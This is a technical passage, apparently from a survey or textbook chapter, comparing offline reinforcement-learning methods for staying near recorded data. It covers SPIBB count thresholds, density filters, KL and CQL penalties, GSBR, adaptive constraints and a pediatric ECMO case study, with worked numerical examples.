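The random error in an average outcome is inversely proportional to the square root of n(s, a), so the average of 500 outcomes is about 22 times as precise as a single one. A mask based on β does not take n(s) into account. Kumar and colleagues' bound depends on how rare the least-visited state is, but their rule for permitting an action does not.

### Copying the behaviour policy where records are few

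Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2017), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, turned this objection into an algorithm called SPIBB. It assumes that the learner knows the behaviour policy, as a company would if its own software had produced the records. In each state it does the following:

1. It counts the records of each action.
2. For every action with fewer than m records, it keeps the behaviour policy's probability.
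3. It adds up the remaining probability and gives all of it to the action with the highest estimated value among those with at least m records.

The training target follows the same rule. If P is the total probability that the behaviour policy gives to the well-recorded actions in the next state, then:

target = r + γ × [sum of β(a′|s′) Q(s′, a′) over rarely recorded actions + P × max Q(s′, a′) over well-recorded actions]

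In the earlier example, actions A, B, C and D have probabilities of 0.50, 0.30, 0.17 and 0.03 and estimated values of 5, 6, 8 and 12. After 100 visits to the state, the data contain about three records of D. With a count threshold of 10, SPIBB keeps D at 3 per cent and moves the other 97 per cent to C. This gains 0.97 × 8 − (0.50 × 5 + 0.30 × 6 + 0.17 × 8) = 2.1 points over the behaviour policy. The gain is the same whether D is worth 12, 1 or −50, because both policies take D equally often. The estimate for D still enters the targets of states that lead to this one, but with a weight of only 3 per cent.

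SPIBB's choice changes as data accumulate, while the mask's stays the same:

| Visits to the state | Records of D | Mask with τ = 0.3 | SPIBB with a count threshold of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | Always C | Copies the behaviour policy |
| 100 | 3 | Always C | C 97%, D 3% |
| 10,000 | 300 | Always C | Always D if it is worth 12, always C if it is worth 1 |

The mask already allows C after ten visits, based on about two records, but still excludes D after 10,000 visits, when 300 records would be enough to judge whether D is good.

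Laroche and colleagues also tested a looser variant, which may take a rarely recorded action less often than the behaviour policy did, but never more often. If the three records of D ended badly, the variant can drop D, whereas SPIBB keeps taking it 3 per cent of the time. Three bad results may be chance, so the variant has no guarantee, but it was safer than SPIBB in most of the experiments. It benefits when the behaviour policy already avoids bad actions, because rare actions are then usually worse than average. With data from a random policy, this advantage disappeared and SPIBB did slightly better.

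### What the guarantee requires

Laroche and colleagues proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the new policy's true expected return is at most ζ below the behaviour policy's:

ζ = 4V/(1 − γ) × √[(2/m) × log(2 × S × A × 2^S / δ)] − estimated improvement

Here m is the count threshold, S and A are the numbers of states and actions, and V is the largest possible size of a return. The estimated improvement is the new policy's advantage over the old one in a model of the environment built from the records. Quadrupling m halves the first term, but it also leaves the learner fewer actions to choose from, which reduces the estimated improvement.

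Scholl, Dietrich and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations*, calculated the count threshold that this formula requires in Wet Chicken, a benchmark with only 25 states and 5 actions. A boat earns more the closer it gets to a waterfall, but returns to the start if it goes over. The threshold has to be 1,832,114 to give 95 per cent confidence of losing no more than 8 points, without relying on any estimated improvement. When they tuned the threshold, 7 performed best.

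Even 1.8 million records per action would give only a weak assurance. A loss of 8 points would lower the behaviour policy's score from about 29.5 to 21.5, close to the 20.7 scored by acting at random. With the tuned threshold of 7, the first term of the formula is about 4,100 points, although every return in this problem lies between 0 and 80.

Part of the excess comes from the 2^S in the formula, which allows for the possibility that any action leads to any state. Wienhöft, Suilen and colleagues (2023), in *More for Less*, removed this term by analysing an action with many possible outcomes as a chain of steps with two outcomes each. The required count then grows with the logarithm of the number of states instead of in proportion to it. But for a problem with 100 states, 4 actions, returns of at most 1 and a discount factor of 0.95, the counts are still large. To give 90 per cent confidence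 of losing at most 0.1, the original formula requires about 100 million records of each action in each state, and the improved versions require more than 10 million.

In practice, researchers tune the count threshold much as they would tune τ. The theorem gives a reason to expect that more records make improvement safer, but its guarantee doesn't cover any threshold that researchers use.

A fixed cut-off of ten records also treats nine as worthless and ten as sufficient. *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes, 2019) instead limits the total change in action probabilities in each state, giving more weight to changes for actions with fewer records. Its main safety proof depended on an assumption that Scholl and colleagues later showed to be unreasonable. They tested randomly generated problems and found none with a discount factor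 above 0.6 in which the assumption held throughout.

Scholl and colleagues restored a guarantee by also requiring the new policy to look at least as good as the old one in every state. On Wet Chicken, where the best possible policy scores 43.1, the worst 1 per cent of runs with this method averaged 32.1 after a million recorded steps. The average rose to 35.4 when they replaced the count-based error estimate with one that also accounts for how much outcomes vary.

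That improvement points to a limit of counting. An action with rare disasters needs many more records than one that always has the same result. If a treatment kills one patient in a hundred, it has about a 90 per cent chance of reaching a threshold of 10 records without a death.

### How small thresholds perform

Laroche and colleagues nevertheless got good results with thresholds of about 5 to 20. Their first test was a 5 × 5 grid in which the learner sometimes slips in the wrong direction. They generated a dataset and trained each algorithm on it, repeating this 100,000 times. Ordinary learning improved on the behaviour policy on average but sometimes produced disastrous policies, even from large datasets. The behaviour policy took some actions so rarely that the dataset held only one or two records of them, and the learner favoured those actions when the recorded results were lucky. SPIBB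 avoided disastrous policies even in the worst 1 per cent of runs, apart from slight failures when both the threshold and the dataset were very small.

How much performance SPIBB lost depended on the behaviour policy it was copying. On randomly generated problems with 50 states, when the behaviour policy was nearly optimal, only the SPIBB algorithms were safe in the worst 1 per cent of runs. When the behaviour policy was poor and highly random, SPIBB was too cautious on small datasets, and ordinary learning did better both on average and in the worst cases.

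### When the behaviour policy is unknown

Nobody can look up the probabilities with which a group of doctors chooses treatments. Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy*, therefore estimated the behaviour policy from the records and gave the estimate to SPIBB. In a problem with a finite list of states, the estimate is simply the share of visits on which the policy took each action. They proved that the permitted loss ζ then grows by:

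2R/(1 − γ) × √[(3 × S × A + 4 log(1/δ′)) / (2N)]

R is the largest possible size of a single reward, N is the number of complete runs in the data, and δ′ sets the confidence in the estimated policy. No count threshold removes this term. Otherwise, as Simão and colleagues point out, one could take an empty dataset, pretend that an optimal policy had produced it and expect to do at least as well as that policy. The term depends on the number of runs rather than steps because later steps in a run depend on earlier ones, so a thousand steps from one patient provide less information than a thousand steps from fifty.

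They tested the method on a simulated helicopter that has to fly to a corner, with 1,000 datasets of each size. The table gives the share of trained policies that beat the behaviour policy's average score:

| Method | 3,000 records | 10,000 records |
|---|---|---|
| SPIBB with the true behaviour policy | 92.8% | 99.2% |
| SPIBB with a neural imitation model | 58.2% | 97.3% |
| SPIBB with an estimate from counts | 51.4% | 93.0% |
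| Ordinary deep Q-learning | 0.1% | 7.6% |

All three versions of SPIBB used counts to decide where the policy could change. Elsewhere they copied probabilities, and a neural imitation model worked better than counts for estimating these. So counting didn't remove the need for an imitation model here. SPIBB needs the model's probabilities for the actions with the fewest records, where they are hardest to learn. On the smaller dataset, replacing the true policy with the neural estimate reduced the success rate by about 35 percentage points.

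### Excluding rare states as well as rare actions

*Provably Good Batch Reinforcement Learning Without Great Exploration* (Liu, Agarwal and colleagues, 2020) showed how this dependence can go wrong. Suppose a state occurs once in the records, with a single action that happened to earn 20 points. The estimated behaviour policy takes that action with probability 1. SPIBB copies this probability because there are too few records to change it, so the target for reaching the state includes the full 20 points. A mask based on action probability also permits the action, because it is the most likely one in its state. If SPIBB used the behaviour policy's true probability for this action, say one in ten, the 20 points would get a weight of only a tenth.

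Liu and colleagues built two small decision problems to demonstrate these failures, one lasting two steps and the other, which they call a two-arm combination lock, lasting ten. They trained every method 100 times at each dataset size and counted how often it found the best policy. In the combination lock, the probability masks of BCQ and BEAR did badly because they used values from states that were barely in the data. In the two-step problem, SPIBB with an estimated behaviour policy did badly.

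More data initially made the results worse. Small datasets contained none of the rare events. Larger ones contained a few, which produced misleading value estimates that the learners relied on. Only very large datasets had enough records to correct these estimates.

The remedy Liu and colleagues propose is to filter on the joint density μ(s, a), which for a finite list of states is the share of all records that have both this state and this action. It equals the state's share of the records multiplied by the action's probability in that state. The learner uses an action's value only if this density is at least a cut-off b:

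target = r + γ × max over a′ of [Q(s′, a′) if μ(s′, a′) ≥ b, and 0 otherwise]

In the state with one record, every action fails the test, so the filter gives the state a value of zero. The target for reaching it is then the immediate reward r, and the learner has no reason to go there beyond that reward. A relative threshold can't have this effect, however rare the state is. Zero is pessimistic only because Liu and colleagues assume that returns are never negative. In a problem with penalties, one would first have to shift the rewards, or the filter could make unfamiliar states look attractive.

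The approach is called marginalized behaviour support (MBS). MBS-QI applies the filter in Q-learning, while MBS-PI alternates between evaluating a policy with the filter and improving that policy. With a cut-off equivalent to ten records, both algorithms succeeded on the two small problems.

SPIBB's guarantee compares the learner with the behaviour policy. The one for MBS-PI compares it with any policy whose probability of leaving the well-covered states and actions is at most ε, including the best such policy. In outline:

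shortfall ≤ (U/b) × (learning error + density error)/(1 − γ)³ + V × ε/(1 − γ)

V is again the largest possible return, and U is an upper bound on the density any policy can place on one state and action. U is at most 1 when the number of states is finite. This guarantee only requires the data to cover a good policy, whereas earlier ones of this kind required the data to cover every policy the learner might consider, including terrible ones. MBS-QI has a similar guarantee, with an extra term that may not disappear as data accumulate.

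The guarantee doesn't always include improvement over the behaviour policy, because the filter can exclude some of that policy's own actions. Liu and colleagues prove improvement only when there are finitely many states and the cut-off is low enough to keep every action the behaviour policy takes.

To choose b, they suggest dividing the number of records a reliable estimate needs by the size of the dataset. If the states are continuous, b can be a low percentile of the estimated densities, so that the filter removes only outliers. After training, the user should check how often the final policy's chosen action passes the filter in the recorded states. If it rarely does, b is too high, and the user should lower it and retrain. In their pole-balancing tests, datasets with more exploration needed a lower b because the records were spread over more actions. Their rule of thumb is to use the largest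 b that still keeps a significant fraction of the states and actions.

This advice doesn't come from the theorem. With n records, the learning error is proportional to 1/√n, so the first term of the bound is proportional to 1/(b√n). If b is m/n, this becomes √n/m, so for a fixed m the bound gets weaker as the dataset grows. The term shrinks only if the required count m grows faster than √n, which is already 100 for a dataset of 10,000 records.

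The evidence for filtering states is stronger in a simulation of a hopping robot. Liu and colleagues added a filter to continuous BCQ that ignored future value from the rarest 2 per cent of states. Without the filter, BCQ learned a good policy and then its performance collapsed, while the filtered version kept its performance. The filtered version also did better at all three sizes of action adjustment they tried, though they averaged only five runs. On the pole-balancing task, MBS-QI tied with SPIBB at most settings and beat it only with MBS-QI's best cut-off.

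### Children on heart-lung support

Extracorporeal membrane oxygenation (ECMO) takes over the work of a failing heart or lungs by adding oxygen to the blood outside the body. *Support-Constrained Offline Policy Improvement for Pediatric ECMO from Limited Clinical Data* (Golivand Darvishvand, Prabhakar and colleagues, 2026) applied SPIBB's rule to the records of 78 children, whose average age was 4.7 years and whose records averaged 80 hours each.

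The learner decides every hour whether to raise, lower or keep each of four settings: the machine's blood flow, its oxygen flow, the oxygen fraction it supplies and the ventilator's oxygen concentration. It learns a separate policy for each setting. The reward is the hourly change in a stability score, which measures how far readings such as blood pressure and lactate are from ranges set by physicians. The learner also gets 5 points when a child recovers from a neurological injury and loses 5 to 10 when an injury appears or persists.

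Golivand Darvishvand and colleagues sorted the patients' states into 100 clusters of similar readings so that they could count records. An action counts as supported if clinicians took it in that cluster at least a set number of times (5, 10 or 15). For an unsupported action, the policy keeps the clinicians' probability, estimated from the same cluster.

They compared these policies with two baselines, an imitation model of the clinicians' choices and unrestricted fitted Q-iteration, a version of Q-learning that repeatedly refits its value model to all the records. They trained on two thirds of the children and tested on the rest, rotating the groups. Disagreement is the share of hours in which a policy's most likely action differs from what the clinicians did.

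| Policy | Estimated value | Disagreement | Balance score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted fitted Q-iteration | −0.18 | 68% | 0.47 |
| Count threshold 5 | −3.04 | 20% | 0.65 |
| Count threshold 10 | −3.56 | 11% | 0.63 |
| Count threshold 15 | −3.56 | 9% | 0.63 |
| Imitation model | −4.32 | 6% | 0.50 |

The balance score combines a policy's estimated value with its agreement with the clinicians, and is low if either is low. The restricted policies score higher on this measure, but it penalises every departure from the clinicians' choices, whether it would help or harm the child.

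At a threshold of 5, the policy keeps 1.28 of the 4.14 points by which unrestricted learning appears to beat imitation, and loses the other 2.86. Raising the threshold to 10 lowers performance by another half a point. Raising it from 10 to 15 causes no further measurable loss and slightly reduces disagreement.

These figures can't show that the 2.86 points were available. Golivand Darvishvand and colleagues estimated value with fitted Q-evaluation, a form of off-policy evaluation. It learns a value function by bootstrapping, as Q-learning does, but its target uses the next action the evaluated policy would choose instead of the action with the highest estimated value. They fitted the evaluator to the same children's records as the policies, with the same kind of regression model and the same settings. They used only the starting states of the held-out children to compute the final average,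 so what later happened to those children did not affect the estimate.

If a few records with lucky outcomes make the learner overrate an increase in blood flow, an evaluator trained on those records will probably overrate it too. The risk is greatest for the unrestricted policy, which disagrees with clinicians in 68 per cent of hours, so its estimate depends most on values for actions they seldom took in such states. That estimate, −0.18, could reflect better treatment or extrapolation error. Comparing estimates with the held-out children's actual returns would partly check the estimate for the imitation model, which nearly always agrees with the clinicians, but it couldn't confirm the estimate for the unrestricted policy, which usually chooses a different action.

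Clinicians may raise a setting because of something they notice at the bedside that the records omit. The outcomes of raising it then partly reflect how sick those children were, and more records would not solve this problem. Golivand Darvishvand and colleagues list this confounding among the study's limits, and state that neither their value estimates nor agreement with clinicians establishes benefit or safety.

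SPIBB's theory doesn't fill the gap either. Simão and colleagues add a term to account for estimating the behaviour policy. With 100 clusters as states, three actions, all 78 children and δ′ at 0.05, that term is about 2.4 times the largest possible difference between two policies.

### Which states count as similar

No two children have exactly the same readings, so without a rule for grouping states, almost every count would be one. Critics can object that this rule is as arbitrary as a probability threshold. In the ECMO study, each training set had about 4,200 hours, or 42 per cluster on average. In an average cluster, an action has to make up about 12 per cent of the hours to reach a count of 5, 24 per cent to reach 10 and 36 per cent to reach 15. With so few records, a count threshold works much like a strict probability threshold, and it mostly excludes changes to the settings because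 clinicians usually left them unchanged.

Whether an action counts as well supported depends as much on the number of clusters as on the count threshold. To reach a count of 5, an action would need only 2.4 per cent of the hours in an average cluster if there were 20 clusters, but about 60 per cent if there were 500. Fewer clusters make more actions look well supported because they pool children who may respond differently. Since the value model uses the full readings, it may recommend an action for a child at one edge of a cluster when all the records of that action come from children at the other edge. All five records may also come from one child on one afternoon.

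Other ways of counting involve similar choices. In the helicopter task, Simão and colleagues gave each record a weight that falls from 1 for an identical state to 0 at a chosen distance. This works when the distance between states is meaningful, as it is for positions and speeds. They say SPIBB's main limitation is the lack of a good general method for measuring uncertainty, since the methods researchers use to reward exploration were not reliable enough for caution.

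Defenders of counting can answer that imitation models also rely on some measure of similarity between states. A neural network estimates action probabilities for a new state by generalising from other states, and its user can't easily see which ones. A clinician can at least inspect clusters, and a researcher can change the number of clusters to see whether the recommendations change. Golivand Darvishvand and colleagues varied the count threshold but always used 100 clusters, so we don't know how much their results depend on the number of clusters.

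## The case for a penalty instead of a fixed boundary

A mask with a threshold of 0.3 accepts an action whose ratio is 0.31 and rejects one whose ratio is 0.29, however valuable the rejected action looks. Critics of such boundaries agree that value estimates are less reliable away from the data. They object to treating a small amount of doubt as decisive. In their view the learner should pay a price for departing from the data, and should depart when the gain is worth more than the price:

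score = estimated value − weight × departure from the data

The result depends on how one measures the departure, and three kinds of action show the differences. An action can be poor but common, like action A in the earlier table, which is worth 5 points and makes up half the records. It can be good but rare, like action D if its estimated value of 12 is right. Or it can be good but just outside the data, such as gripping an object a few centimetres beyond where any demonstrator held it. A mask lets the learner abandon A without penalty, but it rules out D and the new grip.

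### Penalising distance from the behaviour policy

One common measure is the KL divergence, which compares how often the learner (π) and the behaviour policy (β) take each action. With a penalty weight w, the learner maximises

average of Q(s, a) under π − w × Σ π(a|s) log [π(a|s) / β(a|s)]

The policy that maximises this has a simple form:

π(a|s) is proportional to β(a|s) × e^(Q(s, a)/w)

The learner starts from the behaviour policy's probabilities and multiplies each by a factor that grows with the estimated value. For the four actions A to D, with probabilities of 0.50, 0.30, 0.17 and 0.03 and estimates of 5, 6, 8 and 12, this gives:

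| Rule | Share of A | Share of D | Average if D is worth 12 | Average if D is worth 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour policy | 50% | 3% | 6.0 | 5.7 |
| KL penalty, w = 5 | 39% | 9% | 6.7 | 5.6 |
| KL penalty, w = 2 | 18% | 36% | 8.5 | 4.6 |
| KL penalty, w = 1 | 1% | 87% | 11.4 | 1.8 |
| Mask, τ = 0.3 | 0% | 0% | 8.0 | 8.0 |

The penalty lets the learner take the rare action, D. But a weight large enough to limit when it takes D also keeps it taking A, the worst of the well-recorded actions, only because A is common. With w = 2, the penalised learner would beat the mask on average only if the estimate for D had more than about an 86 per cent chance of being right. Always taking D would beat the mask once that chance passed 64 per cent.

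*Fast Rates for Offline Q-Learning with KL Regularization* (2026) notes that as the penalty gets stronger, the best penalised policy approaches the behaviour policy, and the learning problem can become trivial because copying that policy is already good enough. *DexDICE* (2026) compared the two types of constraint on problems with exact solutions, using one set of safe demonstrations and another of high-performing ones. Pulling the learner towards the safe demonstrators' distribution made it copy their poor habits, whereas limiting it to their support let it earn high returns even when those demonstrators performed badly.

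An exact KL penalty is infinite for any action the behaviour policy never takes, so it rules out a good action just outside the data, as a fixed boundary does. *ReFORM* (2026) proves that a KL constraint is more restrictive than a support constraint. In practice, the imitation model gives every action some probability, so the penalty is finite, and its size depends on how quickly the model's probabilities fall with distance from the recorded actions.

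TD3+BC measures distance between the actions themselves. Fujimoto and Gu (2021), in *A Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning*, added a behaviour-cloning term to TD3, a standard algorithm for continuous actions. For each recorded state s and action a, the policy maximises

2.5 × Q(s, π(s)) / (average size of Q) − (π(s) − a)²

Dividing by the average size of Q keeps the balance between the terms independent of the scale of the rewards. The method needs no separate imitation model because it uses the recorded action in each example as the reference.

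This works less well when people act in several distinct ways. Suppose a robot has to lift a tray with two handles, and its five demonstrations grip the edge at 10, 11, 13, 40 and 42 cm. The left handle is worth 6 points and the right one 10. If the penalty is the squared distance averaged over the five demonstrations, it is 361 for a grip at 11 cm, 529 at 41 cm and only 213 at 23 cm, where there is no handle. The penalty therefore favours the gap between the handles, and it is larger for the better handle because fewer demonstrations use it. If an even better grip lies at 45 cm, the learner can still try it, but the penalty there is 688, higher than at either handle.

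Fujimoto and Gu's penalty method scored 979 points in total across 15 datasets from simulated walking, hopping and running robots, compared with 595 for plain imitation and 764 for conservative Q-learning. It used the same weight of 2.5 on every dataset. Weights of 2 and 3 performed about equally well, while 1 and 4 began to reduce scores on some tasks. The comparison didn't include a method that masks out unlikely actions, and Fujimoto and Gu point out that there is no fundamental argument for preferring one measure of distance to another.

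### Lowering the value of unsupported actions

Conservative Q-learning, or CQL, changes the value estimates and leaves the policy free to follow them. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, add a term to the training loss:

loss = α × [log Σ e^(Q(s, a)) − average Q of the recorded actions] + ½ × (Q(s, a) − target)²

The sum runs over all actions, and its logarithm is close to the highest estimate. For the four actions the logarithm is 12.02, while the estimates for the recorded actions average 6.02. Training shrinks this gap by lowering an action's estimate if its softmax share exceeds its share of the records, and raising it if the softmax share is smaller. Action D has 98 per cent of the softmax and 3 per cent of the records, so the added term pushes its estimate down by 0.95α. It pushes C up by 0.15α, B by 0.30α and A by 0.50α.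 The other term in the loss pulls the estimate for each recorded action back towards its target.

For a finite list of states and actions, Kumar and colleagues worked out what a closely related version of this loss does to the final policy. In each state, the policy pays a charge of

α × Σ π(a|s) × [π(a|s) / β(a|s) − 1]

A policy that always takes the same action pays α × (1/β − 1), which is 1α for A, 2.3α for B, 4.9α for C and 32.3α for D. In a single decision, the values after the charge are:

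| α | A | B | C | D | Best single action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 7.5 | 8.8 | D |
| 0.2 | 4.8 | 5.5 | 7.0 | 5.5 | C |
| 1 | 4.0 | 3.7 | 3.1 | −20.3 | A |

This penalty rises much faster for rare actions than a KL penalty does, so a moderate α acts like a mask that excludes D but still lets the learner prefer C to A. A higher α makes the learner choose the poor but common action. If an action lies just outside the data, no records keep its value from falling, so in the exact calculation training can lower that value without limit. In a neural network, the action may pick up some of the value of a nearby recorded action.

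Kumar and colleagues proved that a large enough α keeps the learner from overestimating the average value of its own policy. The guarantee doesn't cover each action separately, so the learner may still overestimate the value of common actions. The α it requires falls as records accumulate, which partly answers the complaint that a mask ignores the amount of data. But α is one number for the whole dataset, while the number of records differs from action to action. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, users often set α between 1 and 10 or let the algorithm adjust it to maintain a chosen gap between the values of recorded and unrecorded actions.

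CQL's strongest results came from mixed data. On three datasets that combined random and expert behaviour, it scored between 91 and 111, where 100 is expert level. The best method that constrained the policy scored between 3 and 30. This supports the critics' argument, since staying close to such a mixture means copying a lot of random behaviour. On data from a single policy, CQL's advantage was small. Its Atari experiments compared it with unconstrained methods, not with the discrete mask. Fujimoto and Gu later ran the published code and got 27 on one running-robot dataset for which Kumar and colleagues had reported 62, so some of the advantage may depend on implementation details.

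Several later papers try to make CQL less pessimistic. *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does so by changing how it computes training targets. *ANCHOR* (2026) finds that CQL's pessimism is useful while a learner has only recorded data, but can limit how much the learner improves on those data once it starts to act.

Checking how well α keeps the learner within the data may not identify the value that performs best. Lin, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Policy Extraction for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, tested this on a simulated task with two cubes. They marked out the region containing 95 per cent of an imitation model's actions and counted how often the CQL policy left it. The policy left it least often at α = 2, but success was highest at α = 10. Beyond 10, success fell and the policy stayed no closer to the data.

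They attribute this to excessive pessimism, which lowers all values and shrinks the differences the learner needs to tell good actions from bad ones. This result comes from one task, and the region depends on an imitation model's estimate of the data. Still, a user who tuned α to keep actions within the support would have missed the most successful policy here.

Flow Actor-Critic tries to avoid this flattening by lowering values only where the data are thin. Chae, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Flow Actor-Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, train a flow model, a generative model that can also compute the probability density of an action. They then lower the values of the learner's actions according to a weight:

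weight = max(0, 1 − β(a|s)/ε)

With ε at 0.05, the weight is zero for A, B and C, and 0.4 for D. In the exact version of the method, a policy that always takes D then loses 6.7α points, so D's 12 points fall below C's 8 only if α exceeds 0.6. C loses nothing, whereas CQL lowers C's value as well as D's.

Chae and colleagues combine this with a distance penalty on the policy. They argue that a distance penalty alone fails when good actions are rare, because a weak penalty lets the learner pursue actions outside the data whose value it overestimates, and a strong one makes it copy the mediocre actions that make up most of the data. On 50 simulated navigation and manipulation tasks, their method averaged 60 per cent, against 44 per cent for an earlier method that used only the distance penalty.

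The method reintroduces a threshold, ε. Chae and colleagues set it either to the lowest density of any recorded action in the dataset or to the density of the recorded action in the same example. The choice made a clear difference on two of the three tasks they tested and almost none on the third. They use different rules for different groups of tasks. The threshold is less abrupt than a mask because an action just below ε has a penalty weight close to zero.

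### Penalising only the distance outside the support

A KL penalty charges the learner for abandoning common actions, even when they are poor. Xu, Berg and colleagues (2026), in *GSBR*, propose charging it only for the distance by which it leaves the support. The name stands for Geometric Support Behavior Regularization. Their learner starts with a base policy, an imitation model that stays fixed, and proceeds as follows in each state:

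1. It draws a few actions from the base policy, usually eight.
2. It measures the distance from each of these actions to its nearest neighbour among them.
3. It sets a radius r at a chosen quantile of those distances, so that one isolated action doesn't make the radius too large.
4. It treats everything within r of any sampled action as supported.
5. It charges nothing inside this region. Outside, the charge is w × (distance to the nearest sampled action − r)².

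The policy then maximises the estimated value minus the charge. Suppose the base policy produces the five grips on the tray, at 10, 11, 13, 40 and 42 cm. The nearest-neighbour distances are 1, 1, 2, 2 and 2 cm, and their median gives a radius of 2 cm. The supported region runs from 8 to 15 cm and from 38 to 44 cm. With w = 0.5, the charges are:

| Grip | Estimated value | Charge | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
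| 11 cm (left handle) | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| 26 cm (no handle) | 0 | 60.5 | −60.5 |
| 41 cm (right handle) | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 45 cm (just past the right-hand grips) | 12 | 0.5 | 11.5 |

The learner can stop using the left handle without penalty, although most demonstrators used it. Xu and colleagues call this mode selection, or choosing the best of the behaviours the base policy already has. The learner can also move its grip to 45 cm, because the 2 extra points exceed the penalty of 0.5. They call this local refinement, or improving an action by a small change that takes it outside the base policy's range. A strict support constraint allows mode selection but stops the grip at 44 cm. The adjustment in continuous BCQ also allows some refinement, but only up to a fixed distance.

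A good but rare action avoids the penalty only if the samples include it or something near it. As with best-of-N, eight samples usually miss an action that the base policy takes 3 per cent of the time. If that action is far from the common ones, it then counts as outside the support and may be penalised heavily. But 16 or 32 samples did no better than eight on the tasks where Xu and colleagues varied the number, so missing rare actions probably wasn't a serious problem there.

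### What the robot comparison shows

Xu and colleagues compared GSBR with other methods on 19 simulated robot tasks from four benchmarks. All the learners had the same base policies, recorded data and opportunities to practise. Best-of-N and latent steering both keep the learner within the base policy's support. RLT shows the learner one action sampled from the base policy and penalises its distance from that action. The table gives average success rates:

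| Method | OGBench (5 tasks) | LIBERO (5 tasks) | All 19 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 0% | 49% | 33% |
| Best-of-N | 69% | 66% | 77% |
| TD3+BC | 73% | 54% | 79% |
| Latent steering | 67% | 81% | 82% |
| RLT | 90% | 86% | 92% |
| GSBR | 99% | 85% | 95% |

On OGBench, the robot has to rearrange three cubes. The base policy learned from undirected play and never completed any of the tasks, so copying it more faithfully was of no use. The methods limited to the base policy's support succeeded about two thirds of the time, much less often than GSBR.

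Much of GSBR's lead over RLT comes from the fifth cube task, where GSBR succeeded 95 per cent of the time, RLT 58 per cent, best-of-N 15 per cent and latent steering 4 per cent. Without that task, GSBR's lead over RLT falls from 9 points to less than 2 on OGBench, and from 3 points to 1 across all the tasks. Its lead over the support-constrained methods on OGBench is still about 17 points.

The LIBERO results give less reason to leave the base policy's support. The base policy in these tests is a large pretrained robot model that already succeeds half the time. Latent steering scored higher than GSBR on four of the five tasks, though mostly by one or two points. Its average was lower because it reached only 51 per cent on the remaining task, where GSBR reached 84.

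GSBR's clearer advantage over RLT is speed. Xu and colleagues also measured successes per unit of time, relative to the best method on each task, and GSBR averaged 0.95 against RLT's 0.77. When they set the radius to zero on the cube tasks, GSBR's score on this measure fell from 1.00 to 0.66. That variant could still leave the support, so the drop is better evidence for free movement near the sampled actions than for going beyond them. In one state that they examined closely, the trained policy's action lay slightly outside the support, which is the most direct evidence of local refinement.

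All these learners could practise for one or two million steps on most tasks and for 1,000 attempts on each LIBERO task. Unlike an offline learner, they could therefore correct an overestimated value by trying the action. GSBR also trained ten value networks and reduced its targets where the networks disagreed.

Xu and colleagues also used practice to choose the penalty weight. They tried weights from 0.01 to 10,000 across the tasks and kept the most successful one for each, which was 3 for one task and 1,000 for another. They did the same for the competing methods, and report that GSBR's results on most tasks changed little across a wide range of weights. But a hospital with only treatment records can't choose a weight this way, because it has no success rates to compare. The comparison is therefore good evidence for a soft boundary when a learner can practise safely, but weak evidence otherwise.

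*Adaptive Neighborhood-Constrained Q Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) takes a related approach. It limits the action used in each training target to a neighbourhood around the data, which allows small refinements but keeps a boundary.

### Letting the algorithm choose the constraint

The best type and strength of constraint vary from one dataset to another, so several groups have tried to set them automatically. Han, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Constraint Policy Optimization based on Continuous Constraint Interpolation Framework*, put imitation, KL penalties and support constraints on a single scale. Their policy has the form

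π(a|s) is proportional to β(a|s)^(λ/t) × e^(Q(s, a)/t)

The temperature t rewards variety, and λ controls how much the behaviour policy's probabilities matter. The learner trains only on recorded actions, with weights that steer it towards this policy. With t = 2, the four actions give:

| λ | Type of constraint | Share of A | Share of D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Support only | 2% | 82% |
| 2 | KL penalty | 18% | 36% |
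| 6 | Between a KL penalty and imitation | 65% | 0.5% |

At λ = 0, every recorded action counts as supported, even one recorded only three times, so the constraint is much looser than a mask with a threshold of 0.3.

During training, the algorithm computes the average of log β(a|s) over the learner's actions, raises λ if the average is below a target ε, and lowers λ if it is above. In Han and colleagues' experiments, λ often rose early, when the value estimates were poor, and declined later. They compared this method with versions that fixed λ at values corresponding to imitation, a KL penalty or a support constraint but trained their value functions in the same way. The adaptive version did best on all six datasets.

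On seven datasets designed to resemble industrial and medical problems, it scored 512 points in total. TD3+BC scored 449, plain imitation 435 and CQL 397. CQL scored lower than plain imitation here, which shows how much the ranking of these methods depends on the data.

The adjustment still needs a threshold, ε, which sets how unusual the learner's actions may be. It applies to the average over all states, so very cautious behaviour in most states can offset a reckless choice in one. It also relies on the imitation model. When Han and colleagues used a variational autoencoder as the imitation model, performance dropped on two walking-robot datasets because the autoencoder gave too high a probability to actions they had deliberately disturbed. A mask based on the same probabilities would also let such actions through.

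Other methods adjust the weight of a penalty. *Conservative Query and Adaptive Regularization for Offline RL Under Uncertainty Estimation* (2026) increases the weight as an action looks less familiar. *Role-Adaptive Policy Optimization for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) learns one weight for the policy that acts and another for the policy that supplies actions for the training targets, on the grounds that the best balance may differ between the two. Methods that use masks usually apply the same rule to both.

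*DeFlow* (2026) shows the problem with a fixed weight. On a task with two cubes, one fixed weight scored 44 after offline training and 10 after further practice, while a stronger one scored 7 and then 89. An adaptive weight scored 48 and then 93. On a puzzle task, the stronger fixed weight beat the adaptive one offline, 35 to 23, but fell to 0 after further practice, while the adaptive one rose to 100. In these examples, the adaptive weight avoided the worst failures but did not always score highest.

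### When the value error is larger than the penalty

Defenders of the mask reply that a finite charge stops a learner only if its value errors are smaller than the charge. Take the delivery robot in room 3, where delivering is worth 10 points and opening the hatch is worth nothing. Suppose the imitation model gives the hatch a probability of 0.00004, and the learner has a KL penalty with a weight of 2:

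| Estimated value of the hatch | How often the KL-penalised learner opens it | With a mask at τ = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.6% | Never |
| 30 | 47% | Never |
| 40 | 99% | Never |
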